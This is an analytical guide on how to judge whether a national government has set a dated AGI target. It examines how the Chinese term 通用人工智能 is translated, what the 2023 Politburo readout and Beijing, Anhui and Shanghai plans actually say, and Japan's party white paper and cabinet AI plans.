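# How to tell whether a national government has adopted an explicit artificial general intelligence target with a date

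## What counts as a dated AGI target

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across essentially all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they are trying to build it. It is harder to establish whether any national government has promised to build it, and by what year, because governments publish many AI plans with target years, and commentators sometimes report those years as deadlines for AGI.

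A dispute from March 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties. China had just published its plan for 2026 to 2030, and a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, published a post titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*. The post was based on half a sentence, in which the drafters call on the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Someone replied that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), had appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and that "general-purpose AI" was the better translation. The response was that the 2017 document was not a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set priorities that usually feed into promotion criteria for provincial leaders, so this mention would commit state resources in a way the earlier one had not. The person who had objected to the translation then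 conceded that the phrase was ambiguous.

Specialists who read the same half-sentence mostly saw a modest research interest. In Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology research at a consultancy, said China "sort of" has an AGI agenda. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, the writer Johanna Costigan judged that AGI had a modest place in the plan and noted that the government's one-year work report omitted it. By contrast, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (October 2025) describes AGI as moving from an implicit objective to an explicit policy goal tied to the country's modernization benchmarks.

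Nobody in the forum thread said that China had set a deadline. But the plan ends in 2030, and a careless summary could make that year look like a deadline for AGI by mentioning the two together.

### Narrow, general-purpose and general

Narrow AI is AI built for one task or a few, such as recognizing faces or steering a car. Chinese texts call it specialized AI (专用人工智能). General-purpose AI is AI that people can use for many tasks, whether or not it reaches human level, such as the large language models behind chatbots. AGI is general-purpose AI that does reach human level. General-purpose AI is already on sale, so a government that promised it by 2030 would be promising a better version of an existing product.

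Even people who use AGI to mean something like human-level AI set quite different thresholds. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires AI to perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a single well-educated adult. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has spoken of AI that can perform more than 80% of human capabilities, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. A system could meet the CNAS definition years before it met the one from Rendall and colleagues, and a few people maintain that AGI has already arrived.

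Part of the difficulty is that "human-level" is not a clear standard. People differ in ability, education and access to tools, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that there is no agreed list of tasks or way of combining abilities for judging whether a machine has reached that level. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general in any meaningful way, which would make it a poor standard for generality even if it were measured carefully.

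Researchers also measure different things. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts AGI definitions by what they count as the achievement: performing tasks, replacing paid labour, reaching a level on a scale of capabilities, matching a human psychological profile, or learning new skills efficiently. He then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test, under each type of definition, the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under the performance-based definition. It did not hold under three others, and the economic result was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but the disagreement does not depend on it. The psychological definition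 from Hendrycks and colleagues shows how such disagreement arises. It gives ten abilities equal weight, and GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, scored 57% overall but zero for storing new long-term memories, a gap that counting only finished tasks would hardly have revealed.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, respondents put even odds on AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, as Rendall and colleagues report. Aguilera Briones gives the corresponding year for the full automation of labour, which sounds like much the same thing, as 2116. The forecasts are old now, but a change of wording moved the date by 69 years.

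A reader of an official document needs to judge whether its drafters meant something as strong as human-level ability across essentially all cognitive tasks, but not which of these definitions is correct. The lack of a definition weakens the target. Aguilera Briones observes that whoever sets the definition also decides when one can say "we have arrived," and a ministry that sets its own goal and defines its own terms can announce success whenever it likes.

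### Five questions

As a working definition, a dated AGI target is a commitment, by a body that can bind the national government, to achieve AGI by a stated year. This is a stipulation, and someone more worried about early warning might prefer a lower threshold. Its advantage is that it breaks into questions that a reader can answer one at a time, mostly from public documents:

1. Does the official wording mean AI at human level across the board?
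2. Can the issuing body commit the national government?
3. Does the year apply to achieving that AI?
4. Does the wording commit the government to achieving it, or only to studying or encouraging it?
5. Do resources, responsibility and conduct match?

A government has a dated AGI target only if the answers to the questions on meaning, authority, date and commitment are all yes. The answer to the question on resources then determines whether that target is real or nominal.

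The first step is to establish what the government's term means, because a mistranslation can go unnoticed. A reader who sees "AGI" in an English summary cannot tell whether the original term was looser without checking the original wording and any explanation officials have given of it. If the meaning is still unclear, it is worth assessing the target under both readings. For example, the half-sentence in China's plan says "explore", which is not a promise to achieve anything even under the stronger translation.

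Statements by companies and advisers do not count because they lack the authority to commit a government. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination, but that commits only DeepSeek. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in written testimony in April 2026 that some Chinese companies talk about achieving AGI, while policymakers concentrate on other things, such as making models more efficient. In the United States, a commission that advises Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme in 2024, but the recommendation does not bind the government.

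An official AI target can have a date without being a dated AGI target. In September 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology set a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of computing capacity for AI by 2030, as reported in TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026). One EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second. China could meet this target without anyone having built AGI. The same is true of adoption targets, which are goals for how widely people and firms use AI by a given year, rather than for what AI can do.

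Whether a government has committed to a target depends on the verb it uses. "Achieve", "build" and "complete" commit it to a result, whereas it can fulfil a plan to "explore", "encourage" or "support" AGI just by carrying on the activity. Officials who write "explore" may hope for AGI very much, but they are free to stop looking, and nobody could later show that they had missed a deadline.

The remaining question concerns resources and conduct, which can confirm a target that officials have announced but cannot substitute for the announcement. Useful evidence would include a budget for the purpose, a named body responsible for the result, and a concentration of computing power on the scale the task seems to need. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, from May 2026, treats centralized computing power as necessary for any serious state-led effort and finds no concerted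 move towards it in China. However, the article is arguing against the idea of a US-China race, and its claim about computing power assumes that AGI will come from ever-larger models, which several prominent Chinese scientists doubt. Large spending can also wrongly suggest that a target exists. In a debate that ChinaTalk staged in early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, the believer cited a $47 billion Chinese fund for semiconductors, and the sceptic answered that economic or military aims well short of AGI could justify the entire fund.

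All five questions concern explicit targets. A government that pursues AGI in secret, or openly without naming a year, does not count as having an explicit dated target. Whether a country is racing to build AGI is a separate question, though much of the evidence is the same.

### From no mention to a dated goal with means

Six findings cover the possible cases. A simple yes or no would not distinguish a government that funds AGI research from one that ignores AGI. The example wordings are invented.

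| Finding | What officials have written | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | AI appears only through its uses, industries or infrastructure | "Hospitals will adopt AI diagnosis by 2030." |
| Mention | AGI appears, but nobody has to do anything about it | "AGI may transform the economy." |
| Research direction | Support for studying AGI or possible routes to it | "Encourage research into paths to AGI." |
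| Undated goal | A commitment to achieve AGI, with no year | "The nation will build AGI." |
| Dated goal | A commitment to achieve AGI by a stated year | "The nation will build AGI by 2035." |
| Dated goal with means | The same, plus money, a responsible body and some check on progress | "The science ministry will build AGI by 2035 within this budget and report to parliament each year." |

Only "dated goal" and "dated goal with means" are dated AGI targets. The six findings apply to any issuing body, so a sound report names the body along with the finding. A city or a ministry may have a dated goal when its national government has none. The findings do not measure how close a country is to AGI. A government with a research direction and enormous computing resources may well reach AGI before one with a dated goal and no money.

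### What a wrong answer costs

AI companies have used claims about a rival's AGI plans to try to raise money and resist regulation. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said the company would need billions of dollars of public money to keep pace. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme, and one official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe a later version of the argument, in which AI companies oppose particular rules, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt America's chances in an AGI race with China.

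Belief in a Chinese deadline would strengthen all such arguments. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race: a country may lose it, it may set off a war, or the competitors may neglect safety so badly that humanity loses control of the systems they build. The think tank CNAS does not think AGI is yet the guiding aim of China's AI community, but it still advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, a crisis in which a mistranslated noun could matter a great deal.

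False alarms can also help bring about what they warn of. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. It came out around the time of the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and according to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

The opposite mistake is to treat a real AGI programme as ordinary industrial policy. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese technology at Georgetown University, think Western readers are prone to it. After reading thousands of Chinese AI documents with their team, they told Mercy Kuo of *The Diplomat* that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably and that both sides are talking about "the same endgame". If they are right and a government did set a date, rivals who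 had dismissed the wording would lose time to prepare defences or negotiate limits. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, says China does not seem convinced about AGI at present, but he worries that a country that becomes convinced late will pay more to catch up and may act dangerously in doing so.

An answer can also become outdated. ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won its 2025 debate, but added that such arguments change quickly. In its view, a change would be signalled if the government or major investors pooled resources while changing their public tone. This could happen between one five-year plan and the next.

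## Whether the official term means human-level AI

In May 2023 the city of Beijing issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. Three English sources each translate this term differently, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese could easily think Beijing had three programmes. Beijing Municipal Government (2023) used "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)" on its English website. China Daily, a state newspaper, used "general AI" in *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023). Translators for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in their English version of a later city plan that cites the measures, the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024).

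None of these translations is wrong. 人工智能 is the ordinary Chinese for artificial intelligence, and 通用 means universal, common or all-purpose, as in spare parts that fit many machines. It does not refer to human beings. In *论通用人工智能之"通"*, an essay on the "general" in the term, Yan writes that the word can either mark a contrast with AI confined to particular fields or express the pursuit of something resembling human intelligence. In *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, Liu looked at how different fields discuss the subject and found that technical writers have no shared definition or measure of it. Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the 2026 plan also translated the drafters' phrase differently, Johanna Costigan as "general-purpose AI" and Paul Triolo of the Asia Society as "artificial general intelligence".

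A dictionary cannot settle the matter, then, and the evidence has to come from how the drafters of each document use the term.

### Clues in the wording

The best evidence of what the term means is a definition, either in the document or in a later explanation from the same officials. Most official texts lack one, so the next thing to look for is what the drafters contrast the term with. Drafters who contrast "general" with "specialized" may only mean that a system can do many things, but drafters who contrast it with today's AI must mean something that does not exist yet.

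The items listed beside the term also help clarify its meaning, since a goal listed between electric cars and charging stations is probably industrial policy. Finally, the text may specify a level of performance, which a wide range of abilities does not imply by itself.

If these clues don't settle the question, a reader can delete the word "general" and check whether any instruction to officials changes. If none does, nothing in the document depends on the stronger meaning. The test may not reveal what officials hope to achieve, though, because a government that meant to build human-level AI would probably start by buying computers, collecting data and training large models, and so would one that only wanted a bigger software industry.

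### The Politburo readout of April 2023

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's 24-member leadership body, met to discuss the economy. According to the official summary, as translated in CGTN's *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023), China should "attach importance to the development of general artificial intelligence" (要重视通用人工智能发展), create an "innovative ecology" and pay attention to risk prevention. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, describes this as the first Politburo summary to promote general AI and interprets it as the start of a shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were pursuing.

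Early readers had quite different ideas of what the leaders had endorsed. Irene and Westgarth, in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, took the term to mean AGI and noted that it had been in official use in China for years. In 2019 the newspaper of the Supreme People's Procuratorate ran an opinion piece on criminal liability for "AGI robots", and in 2021 Beijing's city government began funding an "AGI Innovation Park". SCMP's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* also used "AGI", but explained it as a more powerful version of current AI, which is well short of human-level AI.

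On the day of the meeting, the brokerage Zheshang Securities (浙商证券) told clients in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* (2023) that the term meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do. It then recommended seven sectors to watch, including smart cars, household appliances and care for the elderly. Its analysts apparently saw no tension between a human-like definition and products such as household appliances, and there is no reason to assume that officials saw one either.

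The readout does not define the term, contrast it with another or specify a level of performance. The nearby items are electric vehicles, charging piles, energy storage and the power grid. This context favours the modest reading, but only slightly, because the meeting was about the economy and any mention of AI would have appeared beside similar items. In the debate staged by ChinaTalk, both sides were guessing about a closed meeting. The sceptic suggested that the Politburo, meeting a few months after the release of ChatGPT, was mostly thinking of large language models. The believer replied that everyone was talking about AGI at the time, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI as well.

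Heide reports that *Economic Daily*, a government-run newspaper, later quoted the Politburo's statement and defined general AI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This only partly clarifies the term, because all four qualities are matters of degree. The chatbots of 2023 might have met a loose reading of the definition, while much later systems might still not count as autonomous under a strict one.

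### The People's Daily article

The explanation that analysts cite most often appeared in *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, a couple of months after the meeting. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, quotes the passage in both languages and concludes that the term is closer to "general-purpose AI" than to AGI as Americans understand it. ChinaTalk's sceptic made the same argument from the article, adding that party media usually clarify major announcements and that this clarification was about systems that can do several tasks, not systems that can outthink people.

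The article does begin with the contrast this argument needs, between specialized and general AI. It describes specialized AI as using a particular set of algorithms to complete particular tasks. But in the next sentence the author also calls general AI "strong AI" (强人工智能) and writes that it "can generalize and make inferences in a human-like way". The Chinese text uses two idioms for a person who grasps a whole class of cases after seeing one (举一反三、触类旁通). The author then describes a system that takes in text, images and speech, meets an unfamiliar task, recalls related experience and solves the problem creatively.

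"Strong AI" is an odd synonym for a multi-purpose tool. The philosopher John Searle introduced the phrase in 1980 for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, and engineers later used it to mean human-level AI. In February 2025 Gao Wen, a laboratory director who had once briefed Xi Jinping on AI, wrote in *People's Daily* that the world was in a "transitional phase from weak AI to strong AI". If general AI means strong AI, and the world had not reached strong AI by 2025, then general AI cannot just mean the language models of 2023. Gao did not write the earlier article, so his usage only suggests what the term meant there.

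The contrast with specialized AI does not show whether the official term means human-level AI, because people who believe in AGI draw the same contrast. OpenAI would agree that AGI differs from a program that only recognizes faces. The article's remark that general AI is in its "early stages", which the sceptic also cited, is also inconclusive, because it could describe either an existing product that needs improvement or a distant goal towards which scientists have taken a few steps.

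This does not show that the article promises AGI, because its author describes how general AI learns, not how well it performs. A four-year-old can generalize from a single example but can do almost none of the work that adults are paid for. The example of combining text, images and speech also fits systems that companies were already building in 2023, since OpenAI had announced a model that accepted both text and images that March. The Star's *AI to drive China's new wave of tech revolution, industrial transformation* (2023) reports in translation on another *People's Daily* commentary from June 2023, and presents it as being about AGI. The commentary lists office work, drug development, remote sensing and weather forecasting as uses, and it raises risks to privacy and intellectual property, along with online fraud. Ordinary software poses the same risks, which suggests that the Politburo's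 "risk prevention" refers to ordinary risks too.

The passage supports both readings, so the entry for the term's meaning in the April 2023 readout should be "unclear". This article is not enough evidence to argue that Beijing is uninterested in AGI.

### What local governments put under the term

Local officials wrote at much greater length than the Politburo, which makes their use of the term easier to test.

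| Document | What it lists under "general AI" | Would "AI" do as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing measures, May 2023 | Computing power, training data, large models, regulation; uses in government services, medicine, science, finance, driving and city management; theory and new research paths | Yes, except for theory and new research paths |
| Anhui action plan, 2023–2025 | Computing platforms, open data, core technology, applications, company growth, a supportive business environment | Yes |
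| Shanghai notice, April 2025 | Embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence | Mostly |

Six of the 21 items in Beijing's measures concern the use of "AGI technologies", for example to answer residents' questions about policy or to provide customer support at banks. A city could not have used human-level AI in its service centres in 2023, so in these items the term must mean large models and the products that companies build on them. Chan remarks that the city's officials use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably, and the plan that the measures accompanied supports this. Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* hub (2023) is about AI rather than AGI, but it includes the same partnership scheme for computing power, similar promises of training data, support for self-driving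 cars and the "urban brain" for city management, and the same phrase about "inclusive and prudential" supervision.

The city's AI+ plan of July 2024, which lists the measures among the policies it implements, set targets for numbers of products. The targets were three to five foundation models, 100 industry models and 1,000 "industry success stories" by the end of 2025.

The exception is item 11, under which the city is to develop basic theory for AGI and pursue new paths through general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI that acts through a body such as a robot) and brain-inspired intelligence. The word "general" matters here, because nobody needed new paths to AI as such in 2023. Jamestown Foundation translates the heading as exploring "new paths toward AGI". The Chinese, 探索通用人工智能新路径, has no word for "toward" and could equally mean new ways for general AI to develop, but on either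 reading the officials had something beyond existing products in mind. Heide also noticed an interest in "intent alignment", or making systems do what people intend. AGI companies study that problem, though it arises with any chatbot.

Elsewhere, Beijing's officials have treated general AI as something nobody has built yet. The Beijing Municipal Government's plan *北京具身智能科技创新与产业培育行动计划（2025-2027年）* describes embodied intelligence as an important technical path to achieving general AI. Its numerical goals are for robots, including output of more than 10,000 units by 2027. The city also backs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose director, Song-Chun Zhu, wants to build AGI and denies that today's popular models are truly intelligent, according to BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025). The city government therefore uses the same term for the work of large models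 at a service counter and for a goal that Zhu thinks large models alone cannot reach.

Anhui is an inland province with an established AI industry. Its plan, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023), in the copy posted by Xuancheng's science and technology bureau (宣城市科学技术局), refers to seizing the "commanding heights" of general AI, but its six areas of work would suit any AI plan. The target reported in Xinhua's *East China's Anhui to boost artificial intelligence innovations* (2023) is for computing capacity of 14,000 petaflops (14 EFLOPS) by 2025.

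Anhui also hosts a yearly national "general AI" contest, which the Jamestown Foundation counts among the signs that AGI was becoming a policy goal. Hong (洪) reported in *2025全国通用人工智能创新应用大赛圆满收官* (2025) that the tracks in December 2025 included cultural tourism, manufacturing and the metaverse. A contest with these tracks is weak evidence of interest in human-level AI. The national industry ministry similarly listed "AGI" as a focus for funding alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic.

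Shanghai officials applied the deletion test, presumably unintentionally, when five city departments issued measures on large models in October 2023. The covering notice in the Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023-2025年）* (2023) refers to creating a "general AI innovation ecosystem". The opening of the measures repeats the sentence almost word for word but refers to an "open and secure innovation ecosystem" instead, and the policy is the same without the term "general AI".

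The April 2025 notice is harder to interpret. The Jamestown Foundation reads its five subfields as a comprehensive AGI agenda. Each is an existing branch of AI research, and the list could have appeared under the standard official phrase "new-generation AI". Yet the list sorts the work by kind of intelligence, whereas those of Beijing and Anhui sort it by customer, and researchers such as Zhu do regard embodied and brain-inspired systems as routes to human-like AI. The notice can fairly be described as supporting research toward human-like AI, but its list of fields does not state how capable the resulting systems must be.

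### A definition that leaves no doubt

Chinese speakers who mean human-level AI can say so explicitly. In a speech in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as "an intelligent system with human-level general cognitive abilities", in Chan's translation, and called its arrival a certainty. He treated AGI as only the starting point for artificial superintelligence, which would surpass human intelligence and improve itself repeatedly.

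In his speech, Wu defines the term, compares it with something stronger and states a level, which is almost everything the Politburo's sentence lacks. That level is stricter than the 80% of human capabilities he had mentioned earlier that year. The speech shows what an unambiguous statement in Chinese looks like. Officials who wanted to announce a human-level goal had the words available. Their not using them is only slight evidence against the stronger reading of their documents, because readouts are terse and officials may find a flexible term convenient.

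Wu used the English letters "AGI", as did Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek when he described his company's goal. Chinese official texts mostly use the Chinese term alone. The letters make it more likely that a writer means human-level AI, but their absence is only weak evidence against that reading. Zheshang Securities and Zhu's institute both write "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term, as if the two were equivalent.

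### The European and Russian terms

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a similar-looking phrase with a much clearer meaning. Article 3 defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and that developers can build into many other products. Chinese writers often translate this as 通用人工智能模型, the disputed Chinese term with the word for "model" added.

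The category exists to determine which companies have legal duties, such as documenting their models and publishing a summary of the training data. As a rough guide, the Act's preamble suggests that a model counts as sufficiently general if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and was trained on a large amount of data. Many models had passed that size years before the Act. A model belongs to the Act's stricter class, for models that pose "systemic risk", if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test involves no comparison with people, and the law presumes that a model meets it once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

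Russia's official term is much closer to AGI and plainly refers to something like it, though Russia's targets are a separate matter. The national AI strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 uses the term "universal (strong)" AI for a system that could, like a human being, solve various tasks, think, interact and adapt to changing conditions. The strategy explicitly acknowledges that no such system exists, and describes creating one as a difficult scientific problem that would draw on the natural, technical and social sciences.

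The same strategy also shows how a stated level of performance can mislead. It defines ordinary AI, the kind that Russian companies were already selling in 2019, as producing results at least comparable to those of human intellectual work on "specific tasks", so a chess program meets the definition.

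## Who issued the document and whom it commits

Whether a country has a dated AGI target depends on who issued the document as well as on its wording. The sentence "China will build human-level AI by 2035" would pass the tests of meaning, date and commitment wherever it appeared. If the State Council, China's cabinet, issued it, every ministry and province would have to write implementation plans. If it appeared in a city's industrial plan, only a few municipal bureaus would have to act on it, and if it appeared in a newspaper commentary, no one would.

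### Chinese documents, from the Central Committee down

In China the Communist Party sets policy, and the state turns it into laws, budgets and instructions. Nearly all senior officials are party members, and the party's constitution requires every member and party organization to obey the Central Committee. A party decision therefore binds the people who run the government before it has any legal form.

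| Document | Issuer | Whom it obliges | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decision | About 200 full members, at a plenary meeting | All party members and bodies, and through them the state | Carry out the policy, with details to follow in laws and government documents |
| Politburo readout | State media, for the Politburo | Officials, politically | Bring their work into line; readouts seldom give a named body a task |
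| Plan adopted by the legislature | National People's Congress | The State Council and the governments below it | Implement the plan |
| State Council opinions or plan | The cabinet | Ministries and provincial governments | Implement it, usually through plans of their own |
| Ministry notice | One or more ministries | Their own departments and local counterparts | Tasks within the ministry's field |
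| Local measures | A province or city | Its own departments and districts | Local tasks, with local money |
| Article in party media | Editors or a signed author | Nobody | Nothing, though officials read such articles for hints |

China's State Council could set a national AGI target in either a notice (通知) or a document called "opinions" (意见). Under China's 2012 rules on official documents, a notice passes on matters that lower bodies must carry out, while opinions set out views on an important problem and ways of handling it. In practice, provinces treat State Council opinions as instructions too, although the name sounds mild in English. The State Council sent out the 2017 AI plan under a notice telling ministries and provincial governments to implement it conscientiously, and in August 2025 it sent the AI+ initiative to the same recipients as opinions.

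The table's order is only a rough guide. Politburo members outrank the State Council, but a readout is a news summary of a closed meeting, and the sentence on general AI in the April 2023 readout assigned no task to any ministry. A readout that named a year for AGI would be strong evidence that the leaders had decided something, and the next step would be to look for the government document that followed. The National People's Congress is legally the highest organ of the state, but it adopts five-year plans whose direction the Central Committee has already set.

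High-ranking documents also tend to be vague. The Central Committee's July 2024 decision on reform called for a system to oversee AI safety and set a 2029 deadline for all its reforms, but left others to design the system. Precise numbers tend to come from lower-ranking bodies, as with the industry ministry's 2030 target for computing capacity. A ministry can set a national target in its own field but cannot make the finance ministry fund it, so an AGI target in a ministry notice would be that ministry's dated goal until the State Council adopted it. Adoption may need only a cover note, since the State Council sometimes approves and forwards (批转) a lower body's document, which then carries the State Council's authority.

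The authority of party newspapers is harder to judge. Some *People's Daily* commentaries appear under pen names that regular readers associate with the paper's senior editors, and these carry more weight than a signed essay by an academic. They still cannot create policy, though they can help explain it.

### Cities, think tanks and companies

Beijing's municipal measures on general AI bind the city's own bureaus. The city can spend its own budget and offer companies land or computing power, but it cannot commit the national budget or give orders to Shanghai. The central government often lets a few places try a policy before extending it to the country, so a city's AGI target would be a reason to watch for a national one. It could equally reflect competition between cities for the same companies.

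State think tanks cause more confusion, because the word "state" suggests that the government has taken a position. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which belongs to the central government, published a complete model AI law, with numbered articles like those in an enacted law. It was a proposal by scholars and had no legal standing. A think tank's report on AGI would have the same status, even if the officials who paid for it agreed with all of it.

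Company statements do not count either, even when the government welcomes them or owns shares in the company. A company's goal becomes the government's only if a body with authority over the government adopts it in its own document.

### Parties, panels, cabinets and parliaments

A governing party's paper commits the party at most, and often only the committee that wrote it. People easily mistake such papers for government policy in parliamentary systems, because the governing party usually controls both the cabinet and a majority of the legislature. In Japan these papers are still only predictions of government policy, but they are more reliable than in most countries because the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) by convention examines bills and major policies before the cabinet adopts them.

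An advisory panel's report commits nobody, because the ministers who appoint the panel may ignore its advice. A cabinet decision (閣議決定 in Japanese) binds the national government, so every ministry has to follow it. It does not bind parliament or private companies, and a later cabinet can replace it. A statute also binds the cabinet, until parliament amends it.

Japan's AI Act of 2025 sets no AGI goal itself. Article 18 provides for a national AI plan but leaves its contents to the cabinet, which intends to revise the plan every year in principle. A dated goal in one edition could therefore disappear from the next without a vote in parliament.

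### Japan's white paper and its two AI plans

A hurried reader could easily misread the Liberal Democratic Party of Japan's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) as saying that Japan has made AGI a national goal. The paper, drafted by a party subcommittee on AI and web3, announces a "new national goal" on its opening page, just below a quotation from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, whom it introduces as the person who coined the term AGI.

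The goal is "Structural Transformation toward an AI-Driven Nation", which means redesigning industry, government and daily life on the assumption that AI is available. Legg's remark that "this is only the beginning of an enormous transformation" is a prediction about society, not a recommendation that Japan build anything. AGI comes up in only two other places in the party's overview. One is the title of the hearing at which Legg spoke, "Arrival of the AGI era and Japan's possibilities". The other is a proposal to develop the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework for AI governance that Japan launched in 2023, "with an eye to the AGI era". The drafters seem to expect AGI without asking Japan to achieve it.

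The party released the paper on 19 May 2026, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026). The full English edition states that the government has "reliably translated" the visions of earlier white papers into policy, citing the AI Act as an example. This claim has some support, so it is worth checking what the cabinet did with this paper.

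Japan's cabinet adopted its first plan, the *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2025), on 23 December 2025, before the party released its white paper. The plan's stated aim was to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", close to a slogan the party had used since 2023. The cabinet adopted the next plan, *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), on 14 July 2026, eight weeks after the white paper came out.

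| In the party's white paper | In the cabinet's second plan |
|---|---|
| An "AI-driven nation" as the new national goal | "AI transformation" across society, without the phrase "new national goal" |
| AI sovereignty, through strategic autonomy and making Japan indispensable to others | Kept, in very similar words |
| Priority for vertical AI (built for one industry) and physical AI (robots and vehicles) | Kept, as Japan's "winning strategy" |
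| Legg's remark on the coming transformation | Dropped |
| The Hiroshima AI Process, "with an eye to the AGI era" | Kept, without the reference to AGI |
| An international AI summit in fiscal 2028 | A summit "at an early date" |
| Support for 3,000 AI-assisted research projects in three years, and 3,000 advanced AI researchers in five | Support for both, without the numbers |
| More than double the staff of the AI strategy secretariat | A stronger secretariat, without a number |

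The cabinet kept most of the party's themes but dropped these numbers, the summit's date and every reference to AGI. The themes did not necessarily originate with the party. The first plan already included physical AI and the concern with autonomy and indispensability, and ministry officials repeatedly briefed the subcommittee while it was preparing the paper, so ideas could have come from either side. However, vertical AI and the phrase "AI sovereignty" first appear in the second plan.

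Neither cabinet plan mentions AGI. The nearest phrase in the second is "highly capable frontier AI", which appears mainly in passages on cyberattacks and model testing. This is stronger than the wording in the Japanese draft, 高性能AI ("high-performance AI"). The translators seem to have replaced the phrase mechanically, because an item on high-performance AI chips became one on "highly capable frontier AI semiconductors". Someone reading only the English might think Japan had a programme to build chips specifically for frontier AI.

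The usual Japanese term for AGI is 汎用人工知能, which the party uses to explain the abbreviation "AGI" in the Japanese edition of its white paper. The first two characters, 汎用, mean "general-purpose" and are as ambiguous as the Chinese 通用. They appear in the draft plan in a footnote on the kinds of specialist Japan needs, where they describe generic software that does not fit a particular workplace. The drafters wanted people who could supply something more suitable. If anything, Japan's cabinet has been steering towards more specialized AI.

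On the scale of six findings, the cabinet's plans rate "no mention" and the party's paper rates "mention".

### What Japan's dated goals cover

Japan's most widely reported dated AI goal is to have about 10 million AI robots at work in the country by 2040, across 18 fields including shipbuilding, nursing care, farming and defence. It comes from the AI Robotics Strategy (AIロボティクス戦略), which a liaison conference of ministries and agencies issued on 26 March 2026 and amended on 27 May. The ministries also want Japanese companies to take more than 30% of the world market, or 20 trillion yen of an expected 60 trillion. *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, the Cabinet Secretariat's summary of the measures behind the strategy, bases the 10 million total on separate deployment targets for the 18 fields.

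Japan's target of 10 million robots is an adoption target, because it counts machines in use. It assumes only limited technical progress. The ministries start with tasks such as inspection, carrying goods, cleaning, loading pallets and welding, and leave work that needs dexterous fingers until about 2030 or later. Japan could reach the target with robots that each did a few jobs well.

The robotics strategy was issued by a liaison conference, which coordinates ministries and ranks below the cabinet. In the second AI plan, the cabinet tells the industry ministry to take the strategy into account when supporting physical AI, but does not repeat the figure of 10 million. The figure is therefore best described as the ministries' target, which the cabinet has acknowledged.

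The only later year in the second plan itself is fiscal 2040, which appears in a footnote on expected public and private investment. An investment projection does not commit anyone to making the investment or achieving a capability.

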